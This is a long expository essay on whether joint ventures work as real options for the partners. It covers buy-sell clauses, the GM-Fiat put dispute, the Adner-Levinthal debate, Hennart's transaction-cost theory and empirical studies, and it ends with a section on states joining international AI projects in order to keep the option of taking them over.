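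A buy-sell clause, also known as a Texas shootout, is meant to produce a fair price without an appraisal. One partner names a price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) quotes a US judge, who wrote in a ruling that this "keeps the first mover honest". If the chemicals firm names $1.2 million for each 1% of the battery venture, the carmaker can buy the firm's 60% for $72 million or sell its own 40% for $48 million. The carmaker would gain by buying if the price were too low and by selling if it were too high.

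Shootout clauses are close to standard in some fields, such as property development, but partners seldom use them. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey by a trade association of American property investment trusts. All 33 members that replied had these clauses in their agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. This might only mean that few of the partnerships needed to break up.

Brooks and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the partner who names the price makes less money by naming an honest one. Suppose a business is worth nothing while its two equal owners stay together and $2 once either owns it alone. Under the clause, the best price an owner can name is $1 for each half, which gives each of them $1. But if that owner can instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose to buy the other half for a penny. The other owner accepts because it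 would otherwise have nothing, and the first keeps almost the full $2.

In Brooks and colleagues' full model, only one partner knows what the business is worth, and a coin toss decides who makes the offer. An uninformed partner never chooses the buy-sell offer. An informed one chooses it only when the value is in a middle range and there is little to gain from the breakup. In all other cases, the partner making the offer prefers a plain offer to buy or to sell, even though the other side may refuse it and leave them both in a partnership that no longer makes sense. When Brooks and colleagues ran the bargaining as an experiment, participants largely avoided buy-sell offers, and some negotiations failed. Fewer failed when both sides knew the value, but some still did. In an extension of the model, a partner that is both better informed and better able to run the business does make a buy-sell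 offer, to extract more from the weaker one.

Brooks and colleagues illustrate the problem with two brewers, Carlsberg of Denmark and Scottish & Newcastle of Britain, which jointly owned a large beer business in Russia. Their agreement contained a shootout clause, but when Carlsberg wanted the whole business, it joined Heineken in a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle instead of naming a price under the clause. The chairman of the Russian business, who also worked for Scottish & Newcastle, complained that Carlsberg hoped to get it cheaply. Scottish & Newcastle took the matter to arbitration but accepted the takeover in April 2008 after months of costly negotiation.

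### General Motors and Fiat, 2000–2005

Fiat, the Italian industrial group, held an explicit put option on most of its car business from 2000 to 2005. In March 2000 General Motors agreed to buy 20% of Fiat Auto for $2.4 billion of its own shares. The two companies also set up joint ventures to make engines and gearboxes and to buy parts. Their main contract, the Master Agreement, allowed Fiat to require General Motors to buy the other 80% later. In *Applying Real Options Analysis to Value the GM-Fiat Strategic Joint Venture*, Ionici, Small and Kramer cite press reports that Fiat had insisted on this right and that General Motors executives believed Fiat would never want to sell its car business.

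General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2003, its annual report to investors, explains that the company would have had to pay fair market value rather than a fixed dollar price. Four investment banks would each value the shares, and the price would be the average of the three closest valuations. General Motors could pay in cash, its own shares or both.

On these terms, the put gave Fiat no protection against a fall in the value of its car business, because the price would fall as well. Ionici and colleagues estimated that the put was worth about $3 billion when Fiat received it, but they assumed a fixed exercise price of $9.6 billion, 80% of the $12 billion that the original deal implied for the whole business. Because the actual price would follow the market, their estimate is far too high. If General Motors had valued Fiat Auto exactly as the banks did, the put would have been worth nothing.

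But Fiat Auto ran into heavy losses, and in 2002 General Motors wrote down its own stake from $2.4 billion to $220 million. It attributed all of the remaining value to Fiat Auto's interests in joint ventures with General Motors' European business, so it evidently considered the rest of the stake worthless. If General Motors had become the sole owner, it would normally have had to add Fiat Auto's debts and losses to its own accounts, and it warned investors that the effect could be serious.

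An appraisal at market value wouldn't have compensated General Motors for that. Suppose the banks had valued the 80% at €1 billion, and General Motors expected owning it to leave the company €500 million worse off even if the shares were free. A forced purchase would have cost it €1.5 billion, so it would have paid any smaller sum to escape. As in the example of the carmaker's call, the holder could profit by threatening to move the business to an owner who valued it less.

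The two companies disagreed about whether the right still existed. In 2003 Fiat put €3 billion of new capital into the company that held Fiat Auto. General Motors declined to contribute, and its share fell from 20% to 10%. Fiat also sold a majority of its consumer-lending business to four banks to reduce its debts. General Motors claimed that the new capital and the sale seriously breached the Master Agreement, and that these breaches entitled it to cancel the whole contract, including the put. Autosport reported that Fiat called its actions "wholly proper".

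In October 2003 Fiat and General Motors agreed to postpone their dispute. Their *Amendment to the Master Agreement* (2003) delayed the start of Fiat's right from January 2004 to January 2005, and its end from July 2009 to July 2010. General Motors could wait until December 2004 to decide whether to cancel, without weakening its case. If it sued sooner, Fiat could bring the start date forward again, to as early as 45 days after the lawsuit began.

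It was far from certain that Fiat would use the put. WardsAuto, a trade publication, thought it unlikely in the near term, because Fiat would have received very little for a business whose market value had collapsed. Euromoney's *GM capitulates in Fiat struggle* adds that a harsh restructuring under General Motors could have hurt Fiat and its suppliers. A few weeks before the dispute ended, General Motors was still saying that Fiat could not enforce the put.

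General Motors nevertheless agreed in February 2005 to pay Fiat €1.55 billion, about $2 billion, to end the Master Agreement and the option in it and to acquire rights to diesel engines, according to its *Form 8-K* (2005), a notice to investors. It also returned its 10% stake in Fiat Auto. The companies dissolved their engine and purchasing ventures that May, but General Motors kept joint ownership of key engine designs and gained half of a new venture to run an engine plant in Poland.

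The €1.55 billion therefore reflects more than the value of the put. Euromoney reports that, by the company's own estimate, the diesel technology accounted for about a third of it, which leaves roughly €1 billion for the release. With its credit rating already under pressure, General Motors paid part of that to avoid a court battle it might have won.

Granting the put in 2000 had cost General Motors no cash, and Ionici and colleagues suggest that the company used it in place of paying more for what it wanted. An analyst quoted by Euromoney called this an error of judgment. Rick Wagoner, General Motors' chairman, said the alliance had still produced a favorable return overall, thanks to lower costs and faster development of diesel engines. Outsiders could not easily check this, because neither company's balance sheet showed the savings separately.

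## The case that most joint ventures are not options

In the battery example, the carmaker finds out next year whether the venture is worth $160 million or $40 million, and then decides whether to buy. Real owners instead have to estimate the value of a business that has no market price, and that value depends partly on how much more money and work they put in. Some scholars conclude that option theory is a poor guide to investments of this kind. Others argue that firms share ownership for a different reason, which could explain the buyouts equally well.

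*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) starts from two features of a traded option. An investor with a call on a share cannot make the company more valuable, and she can look up the share price at any time. But the carmaker's engineers may determine whether the batteries work at all, and nobody publishes a daily price for 60% of the venture. Adner and Levinthal call the investor's position "wait and see" and the carmaker's "act and see". They think option theory applies less as the outcome depends more on the firm's own actions.

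They were writing about corporate investment in general. In a footnote, they treat joint ventures as an ideal setting for options, because a separate company should be easier to monitor and to leave than a department. They add that the evidence on how well firms manage their exits is mixed. The claim that most joint ventures are not options therefore goes further than they did. Whether it holds depends on how many ventures do open-ended development work, where their argument is strongest.

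### Why failure is hard to prove

Suppose the new battery wears out after 300 charges, when the partners were aiming for 1,000. The engineers ask for another year. The partners can show that the process hasn't worked so far on this budget, but not that it never will. Even if carmakers never want the battery, electricity companies might buy it.

Adner and Levinthal argue that one success shows a business project can succeed, but no number of setbacks shows that it can't. They call this the "impossibility of proving failure" and contrast it with Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which a test can refute a hypothesis but never prove it.

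Most business projects have no expiry date, so the people involved can negotiate over how long to continue. More time raises an option's calculated value, so an optimistic deadline can make a weak project look like a good one. A competitor may close off one market while leaving others open. Research that proceeds in small steps may offer no natural moment to decide whether to continue. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that started a project on Monday consciously chooses to continue it on Tuesday.

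People inside the firm also disagree about when to stop. An executive with twenty projects may see each one as an option she can drop. The manager who runs one of them may lose his standing if it closes, and he may not know what else the firm could do with the money. At one high-technology company, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but repeatedly spared.

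Paying in stages protects an investor only if it stops paying after a bad result, and the money spent by continuing can cancel the benefit of holding the option. With a fixed-price call, the carmaker gained $60 million in the good case and lost $24 million in the bad one, an average gain of $18 million. If it responds to the bad result by spending $20 million in each of the next two years on a rescue that achieves nothing, its loss in that case rises to $64 million, and the average becomes a loss of $2 million.

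Continuing is sometimes rational, which makes the problem harder. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes a "rational escalation" that arises from sunk costs, which are money the firm can't recover. A firm shouldn't start building a factory that will cost $100 million and be worth $80 million. But if it discovers the true value after spending $40 million, it should finish, because another $60 million gets it a factory worth $80 million.

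### What strict stopping rules cost

The obvious remedy is to set a budget, a deadline, a technical target and a market at the start, and to stop if the project misses them. Adner and Levinthal accept that this works, but say it can make the partners give up opportunities they discover later. If the partners had agreed to close the venture unless carmakers were buying the battery by December, they would have to close it even if an electricity company had placed a large order in November. It would be sensible for a firm to ignore its own rule at that point, which is why a promise to stop is hard to believe when a firm makes it only to itself.

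Adner and Levinthal therefore expect real options mainly at lower levels of a company, where senior managers can enforce the limits set for a team. They also think the theory suits foreign factories and licenses better than new technology, because the firm can say in advance what it might do with a factory.

Adner and Levinthal suggest that firms that really manage projects as options should abandon them earlier and more often than other firms do. This challenges Kogut's interpretation of his finding that bad market news did not lead to more dissolutions. He took it as a sign that partners were keeping their options open, but it could also mean that they were failing to stop. The answer depends on whether the partners had to spend money to stay. A partner that leaves its share alone after bad news is acting like the holder of a call option, while one that keeps adding money may be wasting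 it. Records of which ventures ended, and when, don't show which of these a partner was doing.

The stopping problem weakens the limit on losses more than the right to buy, because the carmaker can leave a call unused by doing nothing. Unlike an internal project, a joint venture also has a second owner who can refuse to put in more money, as General Motors did when Fiat put new capital into its car business. Losses are harder to limit in a joint research project where each partner has promised to contribute every year.

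### The replies

The same journal issue carried several responses. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, objected that scholars use "real option" in four senses: the part of a firm's value that comes from future growth, a particular project, a choice such as delaying, and a general way of thinking about strategy. In their view, Adner and Levinthal had dealt only with particular projects. They also rejected the idea that flexibility is mainly the ability to stop, since a firm can shrink a project, redirect it or design it for more than one use. They pointed out that a rule fixed at the start reflects only what the firm knew then.

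McGrath and colleagues blame managers for projects that consume too much money. They cite the satellite-phone company Iridium and the online grocer Webvan among the failures that disciplined options reasoning might have limited. Firms can impose this discipline by, for instance, publicly announcing a spending limit or having one group start a project and another evaluate it.

McGrath and colleagues take their own example from 2001, when McGrath advised a team at a large company that wanted to offer services in public places over Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The original plan required heavy, irreversible spending, on the assumption that people would own millions of suitable devices within three years. The team switched to small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later moved the work into an existing business and shut down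 the separate venture. McGrath and colleagues say that changing course was easier because the company had sunk less money.

This shows that a firm can design a project so that it is cheap to leave, but not that firms usually do, least of all without a specialist in real options to advise them. McGrath and colleagues' broad definition is also a problem. They say an investment lacks option value only if it creates no future choices and gives no preferential access to later opportunities, and they quote Myers's remark that hardly any investment project lacks important real options. If almost every investment contains an option, calling a joint venture an option does little to explain why firms form it. Folta (2005), in *Are Real Options “Real”?*, warned that researchers had to agree on what counts as a real-option effect before claiming that the theory explains what managers do.

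Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, accepted that managers are biased but argued that organizations invent rules of thumb to counter the biases, because organizations that ignore optionlike investments suffer for it. Venture capital firms, which commonly release money in rounds, are a plausible example because they make many investments and soon see some of them fail. A manufacturer that forms a joint venture every few years and waits a decade to see how it ends has much less experience to learn from.

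A third response, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that the organizations that keep funding failing projects are mainly those that are regulated or not profit-seeking. If that is right, a battery company should have less trouble stopping a failing project than a regulated utility or a government would.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics had mistaken a strategic trade-off for a problem of implementation. An investment that gives a firm privileged access to a known set of next steps differs from an experiment that turns up possibilities nobody had listed. A firm that wants to stop such an experiment efficiently has to give up some of those possibilities.

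They have the better argument on this point, because none of the techniques that McGrath and colleagues list lets a firm both keep to its deadline and pursue what it would have discovered afterwards. But their critics are right that a project doesn't stop being an option because its owner influences the result. A right to buy at a fixed price is still a right when the buyer's own engineers have helped to raise the value. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that newer research also covers endogenous uncertainty.

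The lack of a visible price remains a practical problem. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* cites earlier warnings that managers may exercise options by mistake or drop ones that would have given them an advantage. A partner may therefore hold an option but gain little from it. *Real Options Logic Revisited* offers some evidence on how firms fare when they manage projects as options. It reports that funding product development in stages was associated with higher sales of new products, but that neither a small first commitment nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect by itself.

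### Sharing ownership because neither partner can buy what it needs

Even a partner that could stop in time might have joined with no interest in a later purchase. Transaction-cost economics offers another reason to share ownership. It explains who owns what by the cost of making and enforcing deals, and the economist Jean-François Hennart has applied it to joint ventures since the 1980s.

If the chemicals firm could put all its know-how into a patent, the carmaker could pay for a license and own the battery factory alone. But much of the know-how lies in the engineers' experience, and neither side can say in advance how much of their help the carmaker will need. Hennart (2020), in *More than intent*, argues that shared ownership solves this problem. Under an ordinary contract, the parties must agree a price before anyone does the work. The owners of a joint venture instead divide whatever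 profit is left at the end, so they don't have to price each contribution beforehand. Because they wait for their money, they also want a say in running the business.

Hennart (1988), in *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, explains that buying the whole chemicals firm can be a bad idea for the carmaker when managing it would be too costly. He calls a venture like the carmaker's, which combines different resources, a "link" joint venture. In a "scale" joint venture, the partners want the same thing, such as a supply of some material, but an efficient plant is too big for any one of them to own.

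In a link venture, both partners' contributions must be hard to buy. Hennart (2009), in *Down with MNE-centric theories!*, criticized earlier accounts of foreign expansion for treating ownership as the multinational's decision alone, or for assuming that the multinational could get whatever it needed locally. A local firm with something scarce to offer can insist on a share of the ownership. Hennart's 2020 article applies this argument to a small firm that has a product or know-how and a large firm that can distribute it.

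| Small firm's product or know-how | Large firm's distribution | What Hennart expects | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to obtain | Easy to obtain | Ordinary buying and selling | A consultant doing routine work |
| Easy to obtain | Hard to obtain | The large firm copies, licenses or buys what it wants | Amazon and its outside sellers |
| Hard to obtain | Easy to obtain | The small firm sells through the large one by contract | CTT Systems, which supplies humidifiers to Boeing and Airbus |
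| Hard to obtain | Hard to obtain | A joint venture | The drug company Ciba-Geigy and the biotechnology firm Alza |

An asset is "hard to obtain" only if a firm cannot, on reasonable terms, buy it, pay for its services, hire people who could reproduce it, or buy the company that has it. The goods of Amazon's outside sellers often don't meet this condition because others make the same goods. Hennart cites research by Zhu and Liu, who found that in ten months Amazon replaced 3% of the outside sellers' products they studied with its own, and tended to choose the most successful.

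A joint venture becomes unstable when one partner's contribution is no longer hard to obtain. The carmaker's engineers may learn to run the plant without help, or another company may start selling the same process. The carmaker then has no reason to keep sharing the profits, and it may buy its partner out. Partners can delay this by hiding what they know. GE of the United States and Snecma of France, which own the jet-engine maker CFM International, supplied parts to each other in a form that concealed the know-how behind them.

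### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Buyouts by themselves fit both explanations, and so do contracts with no option clause. Kogut thought a joint venture could be an option without such a clause, and partners of the kind Hennart describes may have no reason to ask for one. Under both explanations, the likely buyer is also the partner that can do more with the business alone.

Hennart's theory can also explain Kogut's finding that unexpected growth leads to acquisitions. In a scale venture, growth may let each partner use the plant's full capacity by itself, which ends the need to share it. Growth can also bring new suppliers and trained workers into an industry, so know-how that only one firm used to have becomes easier to buy.

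A buyout in a year without surprises would be more informative. If the carmaker buys while sales are flat, soon after its engineers have taken over running the plant, Hennart's explanation fits and good news about demand can't be the cause. A defender of the options view could reply that the carmaker held an option on its own learning, but then the two explanations become hard to tell apart. A buyout after demand jumps, while the carmaker still depends on the seller's know-how, would favor Kogut's explanation.

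Long-lasting ventures also suggest that most joint ventures are not options. GE and Snecma have made engines together since the 1970s, and neither has bought the other out, even though air travel has grown enormously. Hennart would expect this as long as each company still needs what the other knows. The lack of a buyout is harder to explain if either joined mainly for the chance to buy, although the French state owned Snecma for decades and might have refused to sell.

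A better test is whether firms choose joint ventures over outright purchases more often when demand is hard to forecast, as they should if they value the option. Hennart's theory doesn't directly predict this, since know-how doesn't become harder to buy just because demand is harder to forecast.

Uncertainty about the partner is a less useful test. Chi and McGuire separate the loss a firm expects from its partner stealing its know-how from the firm's uncertainty about how the partner will behave. In their model, a larger expected loss makes a joint venture less attractive, because owning everything itself would give the firm a chance to keep its know-how secret. Greater uncertainty makes a joint venture more attractive, provided the firm can reveal a little at first, see how the partner behaves, and then decide whether to continue. A researcher who measured both as "partner risk" could find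 an effect in either direction. Cuypers and Martin (2007), in *Joint Ventures and Real Options*, compared the predictions of option theory with those of transaction-cost and other theories, and later ran their own test.

Both explanations can be true of the same venture. Chi and McGuire, like Hennart, start from the point that useful differences between two firms aren't enough to justify a joint venture, because one firm could buy what it needs from the other. Something must also make that purchase inefficient now. The prospect of a purchase later can then affect whether the firms form the venture and on what terms.

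The accounts differ most over a partner that brings only money. Money is usually the easiest contribution to get elsewhere, so Hennart's theory gives little reason for such a partner to own a share, except perhaps when the business is too risky for banks to lend to. If the partner takes a small share anyway and pays extra for the right to buy the rest, it most likely wanted the option.

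## Whether firms behave like holders of options

Researchers can rarely observe a firm paying for the right to buy out its partner. Since Kogut's test on 92 ventures, most have instead looked for behavior that would distinguish an option holder from an ordinary co-owner. The holder of a call option should buy after good news, once most of the uncertainty has gone. It should share ownership and start with a small share while the future is hard to predict. If the option is worth what the theory says, such ventures should also increase the firm's value or limit its losses.

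### Buying after good news

Folta and Miller (2002), in *Real options in equity partnerships*, used data on minority investments in biotechnology to study when investors buy more shares. Suppose a drug company owns 15% of a small firm that is developing a new kind of vaccine. It can buy more shares now or wait. Folta and Miller expected it to buy once the uncertainty about a valuable technology had resolved. They used an event-history model, from the same family of methods as Kogut's hazard model. They recorded any further purchase of shares as one kind of event, and a purchase that took the investor to at least 50% as another.

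According to Li and colleagues' summary of the results, investors bought more shares when the partner worked in a subfield of biotechnology with more growth potential and less uncertainty. The growth finding agrees with Kogut's, but the uncertainty finding is weaker evidence for his account than it looks, because every buyer has an option to wait, even one that owns no shares yet. A drug company that wanted to buy an independent vaccine firm would also hold off until it knew more.

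The results on rivals are harder to explain without option theory. If five companies each own part of the vaccine firm, any of them may buy it before the others do. Investors with more co-owners were less likely to buy additional shares, but this effect weakened as uncertainty rose. That fits Folta and Miller's prediction that investors commit early when a rival could take the opportunity. An investor that merely disliked risk would have had no reason to hurry in the most uncertain fields. The measures are rough, though, because we can learn little about one firm's vaccine from growth and uncertainty in its whole subfield.

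Iriyama considers the evidence on timing mixed. Warner, Fairbank and Steensma (2006) found that call options explain the timing of acquisitions in technology industries well. But Folta and Ferrier, who studied 168 biotechnology partnerships, treated buyout and dissolution as competing ways for a partnership to end. They found that national culture, which option formulas don't include, had some bearing on whether firms chose either one or left the partnership as it was.

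A buyout needs a seller as well as a buyer, but most of these tests look at only one side. Iriyama studied which partner buys after which kind of news, using 167 partnerships between 99 Japanese makers of car parts and local firms in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The data run from 1986 to 2003 and leave out countries that restricted foreign ownership. Iriyama counted news as good when a country's vehicle production exceeded the level predicted from its ten-year trend, much as Kogut had compared product markets with their trends.

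The Japanese firms tended to buy from their local partners after bad news. Iriyama's explanation is that a local firm understands its home market better. When car production falls, the local partner is the first to be sure that the fall will last, so it sells, in effect exercising a put. When production jumps, the Japanese partner is still unsure how to interpret the change and doesn't buy. Japanese firms with much more experience of the country than average were instead more likely to buy after good news. Iriyama and Madhavan (2014), in *Post‐Formation Inter‐Partner Equity Transfers in International Joint Ventures*, again treated experience as the central factor.

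These results don't directly contradict Kogut, who counted buyouts by either partner. After good news, the local partners may have been buying instead. Iriyama couldn't check this properly, because the Japanese directory of foreign investments dropped a venture both when the local partner bought all the Japanese firm's shares and when the two firms dissolved it. In eleven cases the local partner bought only some of the Japanese firm's shares. These purchases also came more often after bad news, although Iriyama had expected them to follow good news. Eleven cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that shares in this industry often changed hands because one partner wanted to leave.

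Good news seems to lead to purchases in American manufacturing and biotechnology. A partner that knows the market poorly may instead buy when the other partner wants to leave.

Option theory also predicts that uncertainty will make owners slow to leave a failing business, since conditions may still improve. Bragger and colleagues (1998) tested this in a computer-simulated marketing exercise. Participants whose results varied more, or who could not buy information, stayed in longer and invested more often. Li and colleagues point out that people's tendency to throw good money after bad, known as escalation, could produce the same behavior.

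A study of pharmaceutical alliances by Vassolo and colleagues (2004) largely avoids that ambiguity. Companies were more likely to leave an alliance if its technology was close to that of their other alliances, a pattern that escalation does not explain. If two alliances might lead to the same drug, the company needs only one to succeed, so the two are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A company that manages its alliances as options would therefore be more willing to drop one.

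Even a perfectly rational owner may not respond to news in the simple way that most tests assume. Sakhartov and Reuer (2020), in *Expansion of Foreign Subsidiaries by Multinational Corporations*, modeled a company that has half its resources at home and half in a foreign subsidiary. It can double the foreign business by moving resources from home or buying more abroad. Buying more abroad is a growth option, as buying out a partner is for Kogut. In many cases the company doesn't use this option even when the subsidiary is performing as well as it can. The best time to expand may not have come yet or may already have passed, or moving resources from home may be more profitable.

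In the same model, uncertainty makes the company more likely to use the growth option if expanding is expensive and less likely if it is cheap. As a simplified example, suppose a second plant will be worth either $95 million or $105 million. The company will build it in both cases if it costs $80 million, and in neither case if it costs $120 million. Now suppose the plant will be worth either $60 million or $140 million. At either cost, the company will build it only if it is worth $140 million, so it has become less likely to build the cheap plant and more likely to build the expensive one. A study that mixed companies facing cheap expansion with companies facing expensive expansion might find that uncertainty had no effect, even if every company managed its options perfectly.

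### Starting small when the future is uncertain

A firm decides whether to share ownership before it decides when to buy, and the earlier decision is better evidence of what the firm intended. *Governance and uncertainty* (Folta, 1998) examined 402 biotechnology transactions in which a firm seeking a technology either bought the company that had it or took part of the ownership. The paper treated joint ventures and minority stakes as options to put off a full acquisition or developing the technology in-house. The data strongly supported this model. According to Li and colleagues, firms preferred shared ownership to acquisition when exogenous uncertainty about the technology was greater.

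This is close to the test that could separate the option account from Hennart's, but it uses uncertainty about technology rather than demand. Uncertain technologies are usually young, and much of the know-how is still in the heads of a few scientists, so Hennart's theory could predict the same choice.

A firm entering a joint venture must choose the size of its share. Cuypers and Martin (2010) studied this choice in 6,472 ventures between foreign and Chinese firms, formed between 1979 and 1996. China suited the study because its government at first banned almost every other kind of foreign investment. Foreign firms entering China could seldom own a business outright, so their view of the uncertainty was likely to affect how large a share they took.

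They predicted that exogenous uncertainty would lead foreign firms to take smaller shares, as option theory implies, and that endogenous uncertainty would have no such effect. Their measures of exogenous uncertainty included the volatility of the exchange rate and the venture's location within China, a proxy for institutional uncertainty. Endogenous uncertainty came from cultural distance between the partners' countries, the scope of the firm's business, and plans to develop a product or process. A foreign firm can only wait to see how the exchange rate moves, but it can learn to work with a partner from another culture, and it gains nothing by keeping its share small in the meantime. The results supported both predictions.

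The second prediction, that something has no effect, is hard to test because, as with Kogut's result on dissolutions, finding nothing may only mean that the data are too few or too noisy. Cuypers and Martin dealt with this problem partly by considering the power of their test, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If a test has a 95% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in the foreign firm's share and finds none, there is probably no difference that large. If the chance were only 30%, finding none would be weak evidence. Power grows with sample size, and their sample of 6,472 ventures is large.

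Cuypers and Martin also ran a Bayesian analysis, which assumes little in advance about the size of an effect and uses the data to work out which sizes are plausible. If nearly all of these are close to zero, the data support the absence of an effect rather than merely failing to reveal one. They approximated the plausible values with 100,000 random draws and discarded the first 20,000, because early draws depend too much on where the process starts. The software couldn't reproduce every feature of their main model, but the results were very similar.

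A simpler explanation for the smaller shares is that the firms dislike risk, which would lead them to put less money into a riskier place whether or not they hoped to buy the rest later. But if that were the only reason, they should also have taken smaller shares when the partner's culture was very different or the product was still in development, and they did not. The contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore better evidence for option theory than the effect of exogenous uncertainty alone. It isn't conclusive, because a larger share also brings more control. A cautious firm might want a smaller share to reduce its exposure and a larger one to manage the risks inside the venture, and these motives could cancel out.

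Cuypers and Martin also assumed that the foreign partner held the call option. That is plausible for a multinational testing the Chinese market, but the Chinese partner might have hoped to buy the business once it had learned the technology. With that reservation, initial equity shares in Chinese joint ventures varied with uncertainty roughly as the theory predicts.

### Whether the options pay

A firm can time its purchases well and still gain nothing if its options cost as much as they are worth. Tong and colleagues looked for the gain in firms' market values. They started from Myers's division of a firm's value into assets in place and future opportunities, and estimated the share that comes from opportunities as

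growth-option value = (V − CI − PV of EVA) / V

Here V is the firm's market value and CI is the capital invested in it. EVA, or economic value added, is a year's profit minus the cost of all that capital, and PV is the present value of EVA, assuming EVA stays the same forever.

Suppose a firm has a market value of $1,000 million and invested capital of $400 million. If capital costs 8% a year, the firm must earn $32 million to cover that. It earns $48 million, so its economic value added (EVA) is $16 million. At a discount rate of 8%, $16 million a year forever is worth $200 million today. The capital and the current EVA account for $600 million of the firm's value. The other $400 million, or 40%, reflects investors' belief that the firm will do better in future, and Tong and colleagues attribute it to growth options.

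They calculated this figure for 293 American manufacturing firms from 1989 to 2000. It averaged 43%, ranging from 12% in stone, clay, glass and concrete to 54% in electrical equipment. They then compared it with the number of joint ventures each firm had formed over a five-year period. They compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms, and allowed for changes in debt, research spending and the firm's industry. The table gives the estimated change in growth-option value for each additional international venture.

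| Type of international joint venture | Change in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.48 | Yes |
| Firm owns less than 50% | 1.58 | Yes |
| Firm owns 50% or more | 0.02 | No |
| Outside the firm's main business | 0.89 | Yes |
| In the firm's main business | −0.09 | No |
| In a developed economy | 1.30 | Yes |
| In an emerging economy | 0.19 | No |

As Tong and colleagues expected, minority ventures and ventures outside the firm's main business added to growth-option value, while ventures in which the firm held half or more and ventures in its main business did not. For a firm worth $1 billion, one more minority venture is associated with about $16 million more in growth-option value. Shares below 25% had about the same effect as shares between 25% and 50%, although the formula for the gain from a buyout implies that the smallest shares should add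 the most.

Contrary to what Tong and colleagues expected, ventures in emerging economies as a group had no detectable effect. Many such ventures fail, and others need continuing investment. Tong and colleagues also suggest that so many foreign firms had entered these markets that competition raised the cost of both the first share and the later expansion, which would make the option less valuable. Even in emerging economies, ventures that were minority-owned or outside the main business showed a positive effect.

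This method counts any value that current profits don't explain as a growth option, but investors may instead have been too optimistic about a firm or have expected its existing factories to become more profitable. Causation may also run the other way, since a firm with good prospects has more reason to form ventures. Tong and colleagues ran two checks for this and still found a positive effect, but they did so only for all joint ventures together, not for minority ventures separately. The effect is also small compared with everything else that moves a firm's value. Adding joint ventures to the model raised the proportion of variation it explained from 48.5% to 48.9%.

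If the options are valuable, we might expect a firm to gain when it uses one. Kumar (2005), in *The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture*, tested this by looking at how investors reacted when a venture ended. Firms that sold their share to concentrate on fewer businesses gained significantly, while those that bought the venture to grow neither gained nor lost. This fits poorly with Kogut's account, in which the buyer uses the option.

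The option may have been valuable even if the share price didn't react. If investors already expected a profitable buyout, the gain was in the price before the firm announced it. The seller may also have captured the gain, which can happen when the partners haven't fixed a price in advance. In Iriyama's example, Walmart bought more of its Mexican joint venture with the retailer Cifra in 1997 as business conditions there improved, and Cifra's shareholders received a high premium. A fair test would add up both partners' gains in the same deal, but Kumar treated purchases and sales as separate events.

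Kumar also found that both buyers and sellers gained less when they ended ventures in uncertain industries. That fits the theory well, because a firm that ends a venture under uncertainty gives up the chance to wait. Both also gained less in concentrated industries, where Kogut had found acquisitions especially likely, so buyouts may be common even where firms gain less from them.

The other promised benefit is a limit on losses. Reuer and Leiblein (2000) examined whether firms with more international joint ventures face less downside risk, meaning the risk of results below some target. Unlike volatility, this measure doesn't count unusually good years, which an option holder welcomes. Tong and colleagues cite this work and warn that a firm may lose more than its first outlay, because ventures in emerging economies often need further money. Even if the loss on each venture were strictly limited,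 a firm with ten ventures could still lose heavily if they all failed in the same recession.

The evidence that firms profit from holding these options is thus weaker than the evidence that they behave like option holders. Some joint ventures are associated with higher market values, but buyouts made for growth brought no visible gain, and shared ownership doesn't by itself cap a firm's losses.

### Rights that researchers infer

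The studies of profit and the studies of timing also examine different firms. Sakhartov and Reuer observe that researchers who measured the effect of growth options on performance did not record whether firms ever used the options. Only a few studies, including Kogut's and Folta and Miller's, recorded this. No test described here follows the same firms from acquiring an option, through using it, to the resulting profit or loss.

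Recent reviews don't claim that the question is settled. According to *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management* (2019), researchers have made some progress but still don't know which traits help managers recognize or use real options, or whether different kinds of uncertainty affect each other. *Real options theory in international business* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviews work on when firms enter and leave foreign markets, what form of ownership they choose, and how they use their networks of subsidiaries. It proposes a single account of the multinational firm that would bring these topics together.

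A more basic limitation of nearly all the tests on joint ventures is that researchers infer the option from what a firm did, without seeing a contract that grants it. Kogut did not think an option required a contract clause, but a researcher who counts every minority stake as an option can't then use the number of minority stakes to show that firms wanted options.

Data on written options are scarce. Iriyama reports that Reuer and Tong found explicit option clauses in only about 1% of the international joint ventures in their sample. The true figure may be higher, because their database covers announced ventures, and announcements need not disclose every term. Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025), describing what appears to be Japanese practice, notes that agreements occasionally give a partner a put or a call for use if the owners deadlock. Such a clause is mainly a way out of a dispute,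 so even a written option isn't always evidence of a plan to expand.

Tong and Li's finding that a firm tends to get either a call option or a larger first share is one of the few results based on rights written into contracts. Researchers could go further and compare ventures that have a fixed-price call with similar ventures that have none. If Kogut is right that the opportunity matters more than the contract clause, unexpected growth should lead to buyouts in both groups. If Chi and McGuire are right about the terms, buyers with a fixed price should keep much more of the gain, and they should have paid for that advantage when they signed.

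## The case that a state would join an AI project to keep the option of taking it over

Researchers can compare thousands of joint ventures between firms, but they have no such record for international AI projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no international organization running one of the world's most advanced AI projects. The case that a state would join an international AI project to keep the option of taking it over therefore rests on argument.

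Parts of this argument come from published sources. Finance researchers have valued a government's power to seize an oil field as an option, and people who design AI projects worry that the state hosting a project's assets might seize them. But neither group claims that a government would join a project to hold that option. That claim is an inference, as is applying the oil models to AI.

The argument is that a state would join because the value of advanced AI is very uncertain and a share in a joint project costs far less than a national program. Membership can also bring data centers, trained staff and knowledge within the state's reach. If AI proves enormously valuable, the state can take over what it can reach. If not, it loses little more than the price of its share.

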